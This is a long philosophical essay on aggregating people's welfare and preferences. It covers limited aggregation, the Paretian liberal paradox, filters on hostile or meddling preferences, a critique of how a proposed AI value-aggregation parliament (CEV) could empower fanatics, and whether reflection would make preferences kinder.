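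Another of Parfit's arguments uses only arithmetic. Suppose we think that one extra year of life for one person is better than one extra minute for everyone else, however many there are. A community of 1,051,201 people faces this choice once for each member, with a different person able to gain the year each time. Always choosing the year gives everyone one extra year, while always choosing the minute gives everyone 1,051,200 extra minutes, which is two years.

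The arithmetic is right, but a defender of Jones can accept it. Over the whole series, everyone who misses out on a year gets two years in minutes, so everyone is compensated. Jones would get no such compensation for his hour. A utilitarian will answer that a minute is worth the same whether or not more minutes follow, so if giving people the minutes is better in the series, it is better in a single choice too. The two sides disagree about whether compensation matters in addition to the size of the benefits, which was also the issue in the original objection.

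### From a death to headaches

Alastair Norcross argued in 1997 that enough headaches would outweigh a death. At each step of his argument, many people suffering a slightly smaller harm is worse than one person suffering the previous harm. Suppose the harms are death, losing both legs, losing an arm, losing a finger, breaking a finger, a week of migraine, a day of migraine and a mild headache, and twenty people are enough at each step. Then twenty people losing both legs is worse than one death, 400 people losing an arm is worse than that, and after seven steps 1.28 billion mild headaches are worse than one death. If some steps need a million people instead of twenty, the final number is bigger but still finite.

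Some people reject the first step in the chain. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, reports an online survey of 532 people, mainly philosophy students and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list. About 32% said that no number of cases of paraplegia could outweigh a young adult's death. Only about 5% thought that enough headaches could. Most respondents (64%) thought that enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh the death but that no number of headaches could, so they need to find a faulty step somewhere between the two. The sample was unrepresentative, probably even of philosophers.

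One possible place to stop is between lasting injuries and injuries that heal. Someone could hold that no number of broken fingers is as bad as one lost finger. But Norcross can add steps in between, such as a finger that recovers after forty years, then one that recovers after thirty, and so on, and it's hard to say which of these injuries no longer counts as lasting.

Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve pointed out in 2003 that arguments of this form have a loophole. Suppose we rate harms from 0 to 100, and harms of 50 or less can never add up to anything worse than a harm above 50. Every harm can still be outweighed by enough slightly smaller ones. Many harms of 55 can outweigh a harm of 60, and many of 52.5 can outweigh one of 55, but if the steps keep shrinking this way, the chain never gets below 50. Norcross therefore needs steps that don't keep shrinking. If enough harms a tenth smaller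 can always outweigh a given harm, 44 steps lead from 100 to below 1. To resist that version, we would have to say that some harm is worse than any number of harms that are 90% as bad, which seems implausible for any particular harm.

The chain also assumes that "worse than" is transitive, meaning that if x is worse than y and y is worse than z, then x is worse than z. Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels deny this. Perhaps different considerations matter in different comparisons, so that the number of people harmed matters when comparing lost fingers with lost arms but not when comparing headaches with deaths. But then rankings can go in circles. Suppose a society would rather save enough arms than a life, enough fingers than those arms, and the life than those fingers. If it would pay a little for each change of plan, someone could keep charging it to switch from one to the next until it ran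 out of money.

Norcross accepted that enough headaches can outweigh a death, and argued that we already act as if they could. A lower national speed limit would save lives, but most people don't think it wrong to keep a higher one for convenience. This example is a weaker reply to the objection than it seems, because most people who benefit from faster roads also share the risk, so each may expect to gain overall, whereas Jones gets nothing from the match.

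### Adding only comparable claims

Voorhoeve defends a middle view, called limited or partial aggregation, on which enough cases of paraplegia can outweigh a death but no number of headaches can. A person's claim to help is stronger the more they would gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. A claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. We then add up the claims that count and help the side with the larger total.

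Voorhoeve decides which claims count by asking whether a person could permissibly put their own claim first. If you were about to become paraplegic, it would be permissible to spend your own money on preventing it, even if the money could have cured a dying stranger. It would not be permissible to do this to avoid a headache. So preventing paraplegia can be weighed against saving a life, but preventing a headache can't.

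Suppose the tenth person is ill, and the money for treatment could instead take nine people from 70 to 80. If it would be wrong for someone at 70 to buy ten more points instead of saving a stranger from misery, the view doesn't count those gains, however many people get them. Unlike leximin, it also lets us cure thousands of seriously ill people instead of slightly easing Darsh's headaches. This seems close to what many people mean by treating everyone decently. But the test depends on what people are morally permitted to want, not what they do want, and plenty of people spend money on small comforts while strangers suffer. The ill person's protection therefore comes from a moral standard, which the view applies to people's claims before adding them.

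Voorhoeve cites some evidence that the public thinks this way too. In 1990 officials in Oregon ranked treatments by cost-effectiveness for Medicaid, the US health programme for poor people. They put capping teeth above treating appendicitis, which caused an outcry. Daniel Hausman, a critic of the view, attributes the outcry to compassion for the dying. Voorhoeve replies that compassion is part of the basis for the view.

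### Verdicts that change with the options

The middle view has trouble when there are more than two options. In Voorhoeve's example, we can save one person from death, a thousand from paraplegia or a billion from losing a finger. Suppose losing a finger is serious enough to count against paraplegia but not against death. If all three options are available, we should prevent the paraplegia, because the fingers don't count when a life is at stake. If the dying person is beyond help, the fingers do count, and we should save them instead. So we would need to find out whether we could save the dying person, even though we wouldn't save that person in either case.

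Voorhoeve thinks ordinary promises work like this. Suppose you have a spare room. Taking in an asylum seeker would be generous but isn't required, and you would rather keep the room empty. Then you learn that an old friend, whom you once promised a long stay, wants to come. You may no longer keep the room empty, but you may give it to the asylum seeker, since that does much more good. The promise changes what you may do even though you don't keep it. The comparison makes the pattern less strange. Privitera (2017), in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, argues that Voorhoeve still hasn't solved the problems that come from cyclical choices.

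Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, raises a problem about risk. If you could cure a stranger's headache by snapping your fingers, with a one-in-a-zillion chance of killing someone else (where a zillion is some enormous number), it seems you should. People take bigger risks when they drive out to buy aspirin. Horton then describes a corridor with a zillion buttons. Each button cures one person's headache and gives someone else one of the zillion tickets in a single lottery, whose winner will die. Pressing any one button seems just like snapping your fingers, but pressing them all cures a zillion headaches and certainly kills one person, which the middle view forbids.

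*Aggregation and Reductio* (Wu 2021) shows that the problem doesn't depend on risk. Suppose saving twenty arms outweighs saving a life, and saving twenty fingers outweighs saving an arm, but saving any number of fingers never outweighs saving a life. You know you will face three choices, each involving different people.

| Day | The middle view saves | Instead of |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 40 arms | 2 lives |
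| Tuesday | 1,600 fingers | 80 arms |
| Wednesday | 1 life | 3,200 fingers |

By Wednesday evening you have saved one life, 40 arms and 1,600 fingers. The opposite choices would have saved twice as many of each.

Wu replies that a defender of the middle view has to decide whether to judge each choice alone or the plan as a whole. He adds that other sensible judgements lead to the same difficulty. Suppose a machine gives you electric shocks and pays you $10,000 each time you turn it up by a barely noticeable amount. Each increase looks worth taking, but after a thousand of them you have $10 million and are in excruciating pain. The difficulty can therefore arise within one life, without any aggregation across people.

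A hospital knows it will face thousands of such choices, so planning seems the better policy for it. But it would have to tell the 40 patients on Monday that they will lose their arms because of choices it will make later in the week. Horton objects that if the person choosing has a weak heart, the right choice on Monday would also depend on whether that person will live until Wednesday.

Horton raised a different problem in a 2018 paper, *Always Aggregate*. Hart (2024), in *Limited Aggregation’s Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, illustrates it with four hospital wards. Ward A has one dying patient, B has five patients about to lose a limb, C has a hundred facing paraplegia and D has a thousand about to lose a finger. Suppose four limbs weigh as much as a death and four fingers as much as one case of paraplegia, but fingers don't count against a death. We should then save B if the choice is between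 A and B, and D if it is between C and D. But if the hospital merges A with C and B with D, Hart says we should save the patients in A and C, even though we would have saved neither group when the choices were separate.

Hart shows that every version of the middle view has to accept some reversal like this. If we pair the wards differently, A beats D and C beats B. He argues in defence that claims affect each other, as players in a football team do, so the best individuals may not make the best team. He proposes comparing each claim with the closest one on the other side. In the merged wards, the hundred cases of paraplegia then cancel out the five lost limbs. That leaves nothing to outweigh the death, so the fingers no longer count. His proposal also avoids a worse result that he considers fatal to some other versions, in which adding a hundred cases of paraplegia to A and only five lost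 limbs to D makes us switch from A to D.

Horton objected that the view can make a rescuer's duty depend on arm span. In Horton's example, two pairs of buttons save the four groups, and only someone with long arms can press a button in each pair at once. Hart replies that the duty depends on whether one choice limits the other, not on whether the rescuer makes both at the same moment. This answers the button case, but someone still decides which choices limit each other. A health minister who funds all four wards as one package saves A and C, while one who funds them as two separate pairs can save B and D, even though the patients and their preferences are the same. In *The relevance view*, Mann defends the middle view against Patrick Tomlin's related charge that it breaks plausible rules of consistency.

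### Caring about each person separately

Richard Chappell, a utilitarian philosopher, thinks the objection misdescribes utilitarians. He imagines Connie, who has one dose of antidote and two poisoned people to treat. If Connie cares only about total welfare, she will feel indifferent about whom to save, as if choosing between a $20 bill and two tens. Chappell agrees that this attitude would be terrible. But a utilitarian can want each person's welfare for that person's own sake, feel torn between them, and regret the death of whoever doesn't get the dose.

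In *Separate people have independent value*, Chappell argues that only those who aggregate really respect the separateness of people. Chappell imagines Aggregating Amy, who has a separate desire for each person's happiness, so five deaths bother her more than one. Generic Jim wants only the worst-off position to be as good as possible. Amy seems a better person than Jim, who stops caring about someone's suffering as soon as he finds somebody worse off, and to whom a second person in the same state makes no difference.

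Chappell is right that adding up welfare doesn't require treating people as containers for it. But Jim's view is easier to reject than Voorhoeve's, which lets everyone with a comparable claim make a difference. And if Amy cares equally about every point of welfare, she will still choose Sacrifice, feel terrible about the tenth person, and leave that person at level 1. Chappell denies that trade-offs between people are harder to justify than trade-offs within a life, so he would accept this outcome if the levels really measured welfare. His reply answers the charge that utilitarians don't see individuals, but it doesn't answer the tenth person's complaint about getting nothing in return.

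### Living everyone's life in turn

Another approach makes the comparison with a single life explicit. William MacAskill has suggested imagining that you will live every human life, one after another. Cleo Nardo generalises this idea in *aggregative principles of social justice*. For each way society could go, the planner combines everyone's lives into one imaginary prospect, then chooses as a self-interested person facing that prospect would. The prospect can be a lottery over the lives, as in Harsanyi's argument, or uncertainty without probabilities, as in Rawls's. If the planner lives the lives in turn, the prospect is

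p₁ ▹ p₂ ▹ … ▹ pₙ,

where each p is one person's life and ▹ means "followed by".

In the ten-person case, with lives of 80 years, Sacrifice means 720 splendid years and 80 years of misery, while Equal means 800 good years. Someone who adds up the levels will choose Sacrifice, but real people might not. The planner would be certain to live through the wretched life, which is harder to dismiss than a small chance of one. Many people might refuse 80 years of misery however much better the other lives became, and the planner would then refuse on society's behalf.

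People's habits of choice, such as preferring good things sooner, can also make the result worse. Nardo notes that a person with this preference would give earlier lives more weight. At a discount rate of 1% a year, each 80-year life counts about 45% as much as the one before. The tenth person's fate would depend on when they were born. Equal wins easily if the miserable life comes first, but Sacrifice wins if it comes last, because its loss of 69 points then counts as about 0.05.

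As an answer to Rawls, this approach seems to concede his point, since the planner does treat everyone's lives as one. The imaginary person who suffers for 80 years also gets 720 splendid years, but the real tenth person gets only the suffering. The approach may still give more humane results than a plain sum, because people fear misery more than a plain sum reflects. It makes the planner take each life seriously, but the other lives can still outweigh any one person's complaint.

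Nardo suggests that such principles are also less likely to break moral constraints. If the model person would never torture an innocent stranger, whatever they stood to gain, the planner won't either. That would be a kind of right derived from how people choose rather than from a theorist. But this right is only as reliable as the people we copy, and many people in history have tortured strangers for much less than a better society.

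### Rights as limits

Nozick's remedy was to limit what anyone may do to a person, regardless of the total benefit. He treated rights as constraints rather than goals. We first rule out every option that violates someone's rights, and only then may we use an aggregation rule to choose among the rest. This differs from giving rights violations a large negative weight. Suppose a mob will kill five innocent people unless the police frame a sixth. Minimising rights violations would require the police to frame the sixth person, but a constraint forbids it.

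If Sacrifice depends on forcing the tenth person to work, a right against forced labour rules it out, however many people would gain. But if the tenth person is ill and the nine won't pay for treatment, that right doesn't help. Nozick thought people had no general right to other people's help, and compared taxes on earnings to forced labour. The rights he defended would protect people from cruelty but not from neglect. A right to treatment would protect the tenth person from both, but someone has to pay for it, so we again have to decide which losses we may impose on whom.

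Risk is also a problem for rights. Lazar observes in *Limited Aggregation and Risk* that refusing to sacrifice a life to prevent headaches fits common sense when we know exactly what will happen, but in the real world we never do. If the right not to be killed forbids any chance of killing someone, it forbids driving. If it forbids only chances above some threshold, then enough permitted risks will eventually kill somebody, as in Horton's corridor. Constraints may also have to give way in extreme cases. Nozick left open whether we may break them to prevent a catastrophe.

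Whether such limits could arise from people's own preferences depends partly on who is at risk. John Stuart Mill thought rights rest on utility, because everyone has a vital interest in security. Sacrifice's total is only 21 points higher than Equal's. If the nine fear that they might be next, and that fear lowers each of their scores by more than about 2.3 points, Equal has the higher plain sum, which supports a rule against sacrificing people. But if the victims always come from the same minority, the other nine have nothing to fear, and the sum doesn't protect the minority.

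People can also agree to limits as a bargain, each giving up the power to harm the others in return for safety. Such a bargain leaves out anyone too weak to threaten the rest. Many people also want others to have rights for moral reasons. That support can be strong, but a right that lasts only while the majority supports it offers little protection against the majority.

One solution is to adopt a right by agreement and then prevent later majorities from changing it. Germany's Basic Law of 1949, written after twelve years of Nazi rule, forbids any amendment that affects its principle of human dignity. The representatives who adopted it acted on their own preferences and, to some extent, their voters', but it now binds Germans whatever they prefer. This method does not ensure that people will use it for decent ends. The United States Constitution also protected a few provisions from amendment,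 including one that stopped Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808.

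## Hostile and meddling preferences about other people

Under Sacrifice, the nine want ten extra points each, and the tenth person's misery is a side effect. But people can also want someone to suffer for its own sake. Suppose nine spectators each gain 12 points from watching one person go through an ordeal, and that person loses 100. The spectators gain 108 in total, so the spectacle comes out 8 points ahead in a plain sum, and it wins a majority vote nine to one. Counting the victim's loss three times would only raise the number of spectators needed for a positive sum from nine to 26.

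Bernard Williams made a similar objection to utilitarianism in 1973. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, describes his example of a majority so prejudiced that its members hate even knowing that a small minority lives among them. Adding up utilities could favour removing the minority if it is small enough and the prejudice is strong enough. R. M. Hare replied that such cases are unrealistic. He granted that a Nazi's desire to be rid of Jews ought to prevail if it were intense enough to outweigh all the suffering involved, but thought it obvious that no actual Nazi had such an intense desire. Chang answers that numbers can make up for intensity. If each spectator gains only 0.01 units of utility from watching an ordeal, an audience of just over 10,000, which Chang considers realistic, is enough to outweigh the suffering.

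Giving extra weight to people who are badly off doesn't solve the problem either. Sen compared two ways of making a poor person better off at a rich person's expense: the government either taxes the rich person and gives the money to the poor one, or lets the poor person torture the rich one for pleasure. Sen stipulated that each person ends up with the same utility either way. Any rule that depends only on how much utility each person has, including the plain sum, a prioritarian sum and leximin, must then rank the torture and the tax equally. To distinguish them, a rule must also depend on what people get their utility from.

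### Kind, hostile and meddling preferences

In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences from external ones, a distinction most later discussions use. BLTC Research's *Preference* explains that a personal preference is about what I do or get, and an external preference is about what other people do or get.

Some external preferences are kind, such as hoping that a stranger's child recovers. Some are hostile, like the spectators' wish to watch an ordeal. Others are meddling, meaning that someone wants other people to live a certain way, whether or not it would be good for them. For example, a person may want the neighbours to stop reading a certain book without wishing them harm. These kinds can be hard to tell apart, because someone who wants to ban a religion may hate its followers, fear for their souls, or both.

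### Two readers and one book

Meddling preferences can cause trouble even when nobody is malicious and the rule doesn't add preferences up. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) proved that no rule can always respect unanimous preferences and also give at least two people a small private sphere where their own preference decides. Sen's example has two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*.

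| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude finds the book indecent, but would rather read it in disgust than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but would get even more pleasure from Prude having to read it.

Lewd's private sphere covers the choice between Lewd reading the book and nobody reading it. Lewd wants to read it, so society must rank "Lewd reads" above "nobody reads". Prude has the same control over whether Prude reads it and would rather not, so society must rank "nobody reads" above "Prude reads". But both of them prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so by the Pareto principle society must too. The ranking is circular, so whichever outcome society chooses, it must rank another higher.

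Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) quotes a version in which the pair's joint first preference is for Prude to read the book. That isn't quite right, because Prude would most like nobody to read it. The Pareto principle only rules out giving the book to Lewd, so society doesn't have to give it to Prude. But if society leaves each of them alone, Lewd will read the book and Prude won't, which the principle rules out.

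### Ways out of the paradox

One way out is to let people trade their rights. Prude could promise to read the book if Lewd promises not to, and both would prefer that outcome to Lewd's reading it. Chang defends a solution of this kind, in which people may either invoke a right or waive it. But enforcing the trade would require intruding on both of them far more than a liberal society should, to make sure that Prude reads every page and that Lewd doesn't find another copy.

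Other critics, including Nozick and Sugden (in *Liberty, Preference, and Choice*), think Sen misdescribed liberty. Nozick held that a right lets Lewd decide whether to read the book, but doesn't determine how society ranks the outcomes. This removes the circular ranking, but Lewd may still end up reading a book that both of them would rather Prude read. The outcome therefore violates the Pareto principle whenever the two fail to make a deal.

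Some also hoped that the conflict between individual rights and the Pareto principle would disappear once the theory allowed for people describing the same events differently. According to Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung has proved that the conflict can still arise in that case.

Julian Blau showed in 1975 that the paradox arises only when people have meddling preferences. Sen hoped that people would come to respect each other's personal choices, and in 1976 suggested that someone can have a meddling preference without wanting it to count. Lewd might want Prude to read the book but regard the choice as Prude's. If society then ignores Lewd's preference for "Prude reads" over "Lewd reads", it can rank "Lewd reads" first, "nobody reads" second and "Prude reads" third. This solution is attractive because the restraint comes from Lewd, but it doesn't help with people who insist that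 their meddling preferences should count.

### Leaving some preferences out

A society could instead remove objectionable preferences before combining the rest. The political theorist Robert Goodin called this "laundering preferences" in 1986. Nozick's constraints, by contrast, rule out certain options but leave everyone's preferences as they are. Goodin pointed out that information about why people want things is still information about their utility, so a utilitarian can consistently use it.

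Harsanyi wanted to exclude preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. In the spectators' case, excluding them removes the gain of 108 and leaves only the loss of 100. Kind preferences still count, and so do many meddling ones. For example, Prude's wish to keep the book from Lewd counts if it comes from sincere concern for Lewd's morals.

Malicious preferences can be hard to identify. The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong, who has considered a similar exclusion, asks how wanting higher status differs from wanting others to have lower status. For example, the pleasure of being richer than others, which Pigou noted, could be ambition or ill will. Punishment raises the same problem. Armstrong's version would allow punishment that deters crime or satisfies a victim, but not punishment for the sake of justice in the abstract. Many people would reply that their belief in justice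 is a moral conviction, not malice.

Dworkin avoided these judgements by excluding all external preferences, partly because he thought they lead to double counting. Suppose a town has to choose between a swimming pool and a theatre. Forty people want to swim, 50 want to see plays, and 20 who would use neither want the pool because they admire athletes. The admirers' votes make the pool win by 60 to 50. H. L. A. Hart, another legal philosopher, objected that this isn't double counting, since each admirer has one vote like everyone else and Dworkin would give them none. Hart seems right that nobody is counted twice.

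Dworkin had a better argument about preferences over how much each person should count. Suppose many people love Sarah and want her wishes to count twice. A rule that gives weight to this preference may have the same result as a constitution that counts Sarah twice, which a utilitarian would reject as unequal. The same applies to a Nazi who wants Jewish people's preferences to count for less. This is a good reason for an egalitarian rule to ignore such preferences, but the argument doesn't cover every external preference. Someone can hope a stranger recovers without thinking the stranger counts for more than anyone else.

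Excluding all external preferences also excludes compassion. In the ten-person case, Equal won the vote once five of the nine cared enough about the tenth person to give up their extra points. If we ignore their concern, Sacrifice again wins nine to one. Armstrong notes that this exclusion would also remove most preferences about social and cultural systems, including the preference that other people have basic rights.

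The exclusion can block something everyone wants. Suppose ten people could each give up one point to rescue some strangers abroad, and each values the rescue at five points. If the rule doesn't count the strangers, it counts only the ten points lost and rejects the rescue. The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argue that any standard of social welfare that depends on more than people's utilities will sometimes reject what everyone wants. Chang replies that a theory can give the Pareto principle priority and ignore objectionable preferences only when people disagree. Such a theory allows the rescue but still forbids the spectacle, because the victim objects. It also still ignores the five compassionate votes against Sacrifice, because the other four people want it.

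The economist Ng would instead ignore a person's concern or malice toward others when it doesn't affect that person's own welfare. If a donor will never find out whether a child recovered, the donor's wish adds nothing to the sum, though the child's recovery still counts for the child. This seems sensible for kindness, but it doesn't help the victim of the spectacle, because the spectators' enjoyment raises their own welfare and the 108 points stay in the sum.

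Mixed motives are also a problem for every filter. Dworkin (1981), in *Is There a Right to Pornography?*, considers people who object to sexual images on billboards. Some of their discomfort may be a matter of taste, but some comes from disapproval of neighbours who like such images, or from shame at their own interest. Dworkin thinks more information wouldn't separate these motives, because our vocabulary for motives isn't precise enough. A society could treat all such mixed attitudes as tainted by moral condemnation, or it could refuse to let anyone suffer serious damage from legal restrictions that only mixed attitudes support. Either policy protects minorities but ignores some tastes that would have been acceptable.

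### Where the exclusion comes from

If a theorist removes the cruel preferences before combining the rest, the result may be humane only because the theorist wanted it to be.

Harsanyi argued that utilitarians care about satisfying people's preferences out of general goodwill toward them. Goodwill toward one person, however strong, can't oblige anyone to help that person hurt someone else out of malice. On this view, the reason for counting preferences at all is also the reason for excluding malicious ones. Harsanyi added that a malicious person still belongs to the moral community, except for the part of their personality that holds the malice.

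This is a good reply for anyone who counts preferences out of goodwill, but goodwill doesn't appear in Harsanyi's formal arguments. The Pareto principle in the aggregation theorem covers every preference, whatever its motive. Suppose nine people want to burn an effigy of the tenth out of pure spite, and the tenth doesn't mind. Under the principle, society must approve the burning, but if spiteful preferences are excluded, nothing counts in its favour. The argument from choosing without knowing who you will be doesn't support the exclusion either. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the ten people at the spectacle would accept it, because their expected gain is 0.8. Harsanyi could apply the theorem to the preferences that remain after the exclusion, but then the theorem would only justify adding those preferences up, and the victim's protection would come from the exclusion.

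Armstrong suggests that people might negotiate an agreement to exclude hostile preferences, since they often care more about their own lives than about controlling other people's. Whether they would agree depends on who the victims are. If the ten people took turns as the victim, each would gain 108 and lose 100 over ten spectacles, so they would all vote to keep the spectacles. If each spectator gained only 10 per spectacle, everyone would be 10 worse off overall and would vote for a ban. But if the victim were always the same person, the other nine would vote against a ban in either case, unless reflection changed what they wanted.

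### When bargaining is worse than voting

Hostile preferences can also do damage when almost nobody has them. A later version of Yudkowsky's AI proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), would handle disagreement through a parliament in which each person has a delegate who negotiates and votes for them. The delegates must act as if a lottery will settle the vote, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. No lottery takes place, but the assumption gives small groups some bargaining power.

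Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, argues that it also gives bargaining power to fanatics. Suppose one person in every 1,000 believes that everyone else is a heretic who deserves as much punishment as possible. The table gives illustrative utilities.

| Outcome | For each fanatic | For everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum punishment | 1,000,000 | −1,000,000 |
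| Lesser punishment | 2,000 | −500 |
| No punishment | 0 | 0 |

Without a deal, the fanatics' delegates vote for the maximum punishment and the rest vote for none. The delegates treat the vote as a lottery, so they see a 0.1% chance of the maximum, which is worth 1,000 to each fanatic and −1,000 to everyone else. The lesser punishment is better for both sides, at 2,000 for each fanatic and −500 for everyone else. All the delegates therefore vote for it, and 999 people in every 1,000 suffer a punishment that only the fanatics wanted. A majority vote on people's actual preferences would have rejected any punishment by 999 to 1. Adding up people's preferences would also have ruled it out, since even the lesser punishment totals −497,500 for every 1,000 people.

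The others could bargain for something milder, such as a coin toss between the lesser punishment and none. That would be worth 1,000 to the fanatics, the same as they expect without a deal, so they would refuse any lower chance of the lesser punishment. They really do want the maximum punishment, so they aren't bluffing to extract a concession.

The deal gets worse as the maximum punishment gets worse. In this example, the others would accept any certain punishment less bad than −1,000. If the AI could devise a maximum 1,000 times worse, they would accept almost anything less bad than −1,000,000. In Cederborg's own example of a lesser punishment, the AI creates 10^15 minds for each heretic to care about, then tortures all of them. A reader of Cederborg's essay pointed out that the problem doesn't depend on such extremes, and suggested a version with five people, one of them a sadist, dividing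 cake and spankings.

Cederborg doesn't recommend simply dropping the lottery assumption, because any solid majority could then do whatever it liked to everyone else, as the nine spectators would. But if the assumption stays, the delegates compare each deal with a lottery that will never take place, and the fanatics get their bargaining power from that imaginary fallback.

### A say over preferences about oneself

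Cederborg proposes a rule to prevent this. If a preference is about a particular person, say Steve, the AI should take it into account only if it counts as concern for Steve's well-being or if Steve would approve of the AI's doing so. Everyone gets the same protection. The AI would then disregard the fanatics' wish to punish heretics, and the others would no longer have to make concessions to prevent the punishment.

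Cederborg argues for this rule from self-interest, saying that Steve should object to a powerful AI that adopts other people's preferences about Steve without giving Steve any real influence over which ones. Cederborg accepts that this won't persuade someone who wants every human to suffer. But it gives nearly everybody else a reason to support the rule that doesn't depend on goodwill, which makes the protection look less like something a theorist added.

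The table compares how the various filters would treat three external preferences.

| Filter | Wanting to watch someone suffer | Wanting a neighbour not to read a book | Wanting a stranger to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Harsanyi's | Ignored | Counts unless it comes from ill will | Counts |
| Dworkin's | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored |
| Ng's | Only the enjoyment counts | Only the annoyance counts | Only the relief counts |
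| Cederborg's | Ignored unless the victim approves | Counts if it is concern for the neighbour or the neighbour approves | Counts |

Cederborg's rule depends on what we mean by concern for someone's well-being. An inquisitor might believe that torture will save a heretic's soul. To exclude that belief, someone has to decide what is good for heretics. If the heretics decide for themselves, the rule comes close to giving each person a veto.

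It is also unclear when a preference is about someone. A plan for a motorway is about transport, but it may require knocking down Steve's house. If the plan counts as being about Steve, he could block the road. If it doesn't, the rule won't protect him from people who want something else and don't care what happens to him. The nine people who prefer Sacrifice want only to live at level 80, so the rule may not protect the tenth person.

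The rule also covers only the people whose wishes the AI consults. Fanatics could ask for an AI that creates and punishes new heretics, who would have no say before they existed. Other people's concern for the heretics would count, but so would the fanatics' wish, and the bargaining could start again.

### How common hostile preferences are

Laboratory experiments suggest that mild spite is fairly common. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* defines an antisocial preference as a willingness to make others worse off even when doing so also makes oneself worse off, and distinguishes it from punishing people who break social norms. In a money-burning experiment that Daniel Zizzo and Andrew Oswald published in 2001, participants could give up some of their own cash to destroy other people's. Most did, and richer participants tended to lose more. In the "joy of destruction" game, two players can each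 destroy some of the other's money but gain nothing by it. Klaus Abbink and Abdolkarim Sadrieh reported in 2009 that players destroyed money in almost 40% of decisions when they had no reason to fear retaliation.

The stakes in these games are small, and some people may destroy money out of curiosity because the game offers little else to do. People may also burn a richer player's money because they dislike inequality. The results therefore don't show that 40% of people would enjoy watching an ordeal.

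Surveys about punishment cover much greater harm. ChurchLeaders' *Lifeway Research* reports that 59% of Americans say hell is a real place of eternal punishment, and 25% say even the smallest sin deserves eternal damnation. Believing in hell is different from wanting people to go there, and many believers hope that nobody does. Still, *Hell to Pay*, which uses a national sample of Americans, finds that belief in Satan and hell is strongly associated with support for harsher punishment.

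David Althaus and colleagues asked whether people would want to create a hell. They surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries and analysed the 1,084 who met their inclusion criteria. They counted people as consistently supporting this only if they agreed that we should create hell if it didn't exist, said that the most evil people should feel unbearable pain forever, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserves such pain. Between 11% and 14% met all three conditions in the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan, and between 19% and 25% did in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. The researchers caution that the samples weren't representative, that some participants may have clicked through without thinking, and that answers to such abstract questions are unreliable.

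Wanting to create hell correlated at only 0.25 with a measure of sadism, so many of these people may see eternal torment as just rather than enjoyable. This is a problem for Harsanyi's exclusion, which might allow their preference as a sincere moral conviction.

Althaus and colleagues also estimate that between 500 million and 1 billion people could count as ideological fanatics, based mainly on surveys about support for ideological violence. They call the figure highly uncertain because it depends heavily on how strictly one defines a fanatic.

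This evidence doesn't show whether hostile preferences would outweigh their victims' losses in a sum, because it doesn't measure both on a common scale. But Cederborg's argument works with very few fanatics. Even if only one in a hundred of the 11% at the low end of the survey meant what they said, about one person in 1,000 would be a fanatic, as in the example. If all of them meant it, fanatics would have 110 votes in every 1,000. They would reject the lesser punishment as too mild, because an 11% chance of the maximum would be worth 110,000 to each of them. Everyone else would accept almost any punishment less bad than −110,000.

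## Would people's preferences be kinder after reflection?

Harsanyi, Dworkin and Cederborg all protect the victims of hostile preferences by telling society which preferences to ignore. This would be unnecessary if people gave up their cruel preferences after learning more and thinking harder. The humane values would then come from people's own preferences, and a theorist would only have to justify asking people to reflect first.

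### Desires about desires

In a 1971 paper, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that people differ from other animals in having desires about their own desires. He compared three people addicted to the same drug. One hates the craving and wants to resist it, another is glad to have it, and a third has no view about it. When the reluctant addict gives in, they act against what they really want. Cruel urges can be unwelcome in the same way, since a father may enjoy humiliating his son and be ashamed of enjoying it.

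A person reflectively endorses a desire when, after thinking it over, they approve of having it and acting on it. If we counted only the desires that people endorse, the father's pleasure would not count, because he himself is ashamed of it.

Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about a desire is just another desire, so it's unclear why it should have more authority. It also isn't always kinder than the desire it's about. Jonathan Bennett discussed Huckleberry Finn, who helps his friend Jim escape from slavery. Huck believes that he is stealing from Jim's owner and ought to turn Jim in, but he feels too much sympathy to do it and thinks badly of himself for being weak. If we counted only the desires Huck endorses, we would conclude that Jim should be sent back.

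Christine Korsgaard's *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) suggests that Huck hasn't reflected enough. Korsgaard holds that people get their reasons from the roles they identify with, such as friend, parent or citizen. To treat any role as a source of reasons, a person must value being a creature that lives by reasons, which Korsgaard calls humanity. Other people have humanity too, so it would be inconsistent to value it only in oneself. If this argument works, anyone who is cruel is making a mistake, and enough reflection would make everyone's values humane.

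### What a better-informed person would want

Other philosophers define what is good or right by the preferences people would have under better conditions. *Aggregating Moral Preferences* (Adler 2016) compares the best-known versions. Richard Brandt counts a desire as rational if it survives repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Peter Railton asks what a person with complete knowledge and flawless reasoning would want their ordinary self to seek. This can differ from what the improved person would want for themselves. Someone who knows every street doesn't need a map, but would want their ordinary self to carry one. Michael Smith thinks that fully rational people would all agree about what to do in any given situation, and that reasons for action depend on this agreement.

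These theories suggest an argument that reflection would make people's preferences kinder. Many cruel preferences rest on false beliefs. Villagers who want to burn a woman as a witch because they think she ruined the harvest should stop wanting to once they learn about crop disease. Other cruel preferences are urges that people disown, like the father's. Correcting people's beliefs and letting them drop the desires they reject would remove a lot of cruelty. It would remove much less kindness, because people rarely wish they cared less about others.

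In the spectators' case, nine people each gained 12 points from an ordeal in which the victim lost 100. If reflection made just one of them lose the taste for it, the gains would fall to 96 and would no longer outweigh the victim's loss in a plain sum. With 900 spectators, though, at least 892 would have to lose the taste for it.

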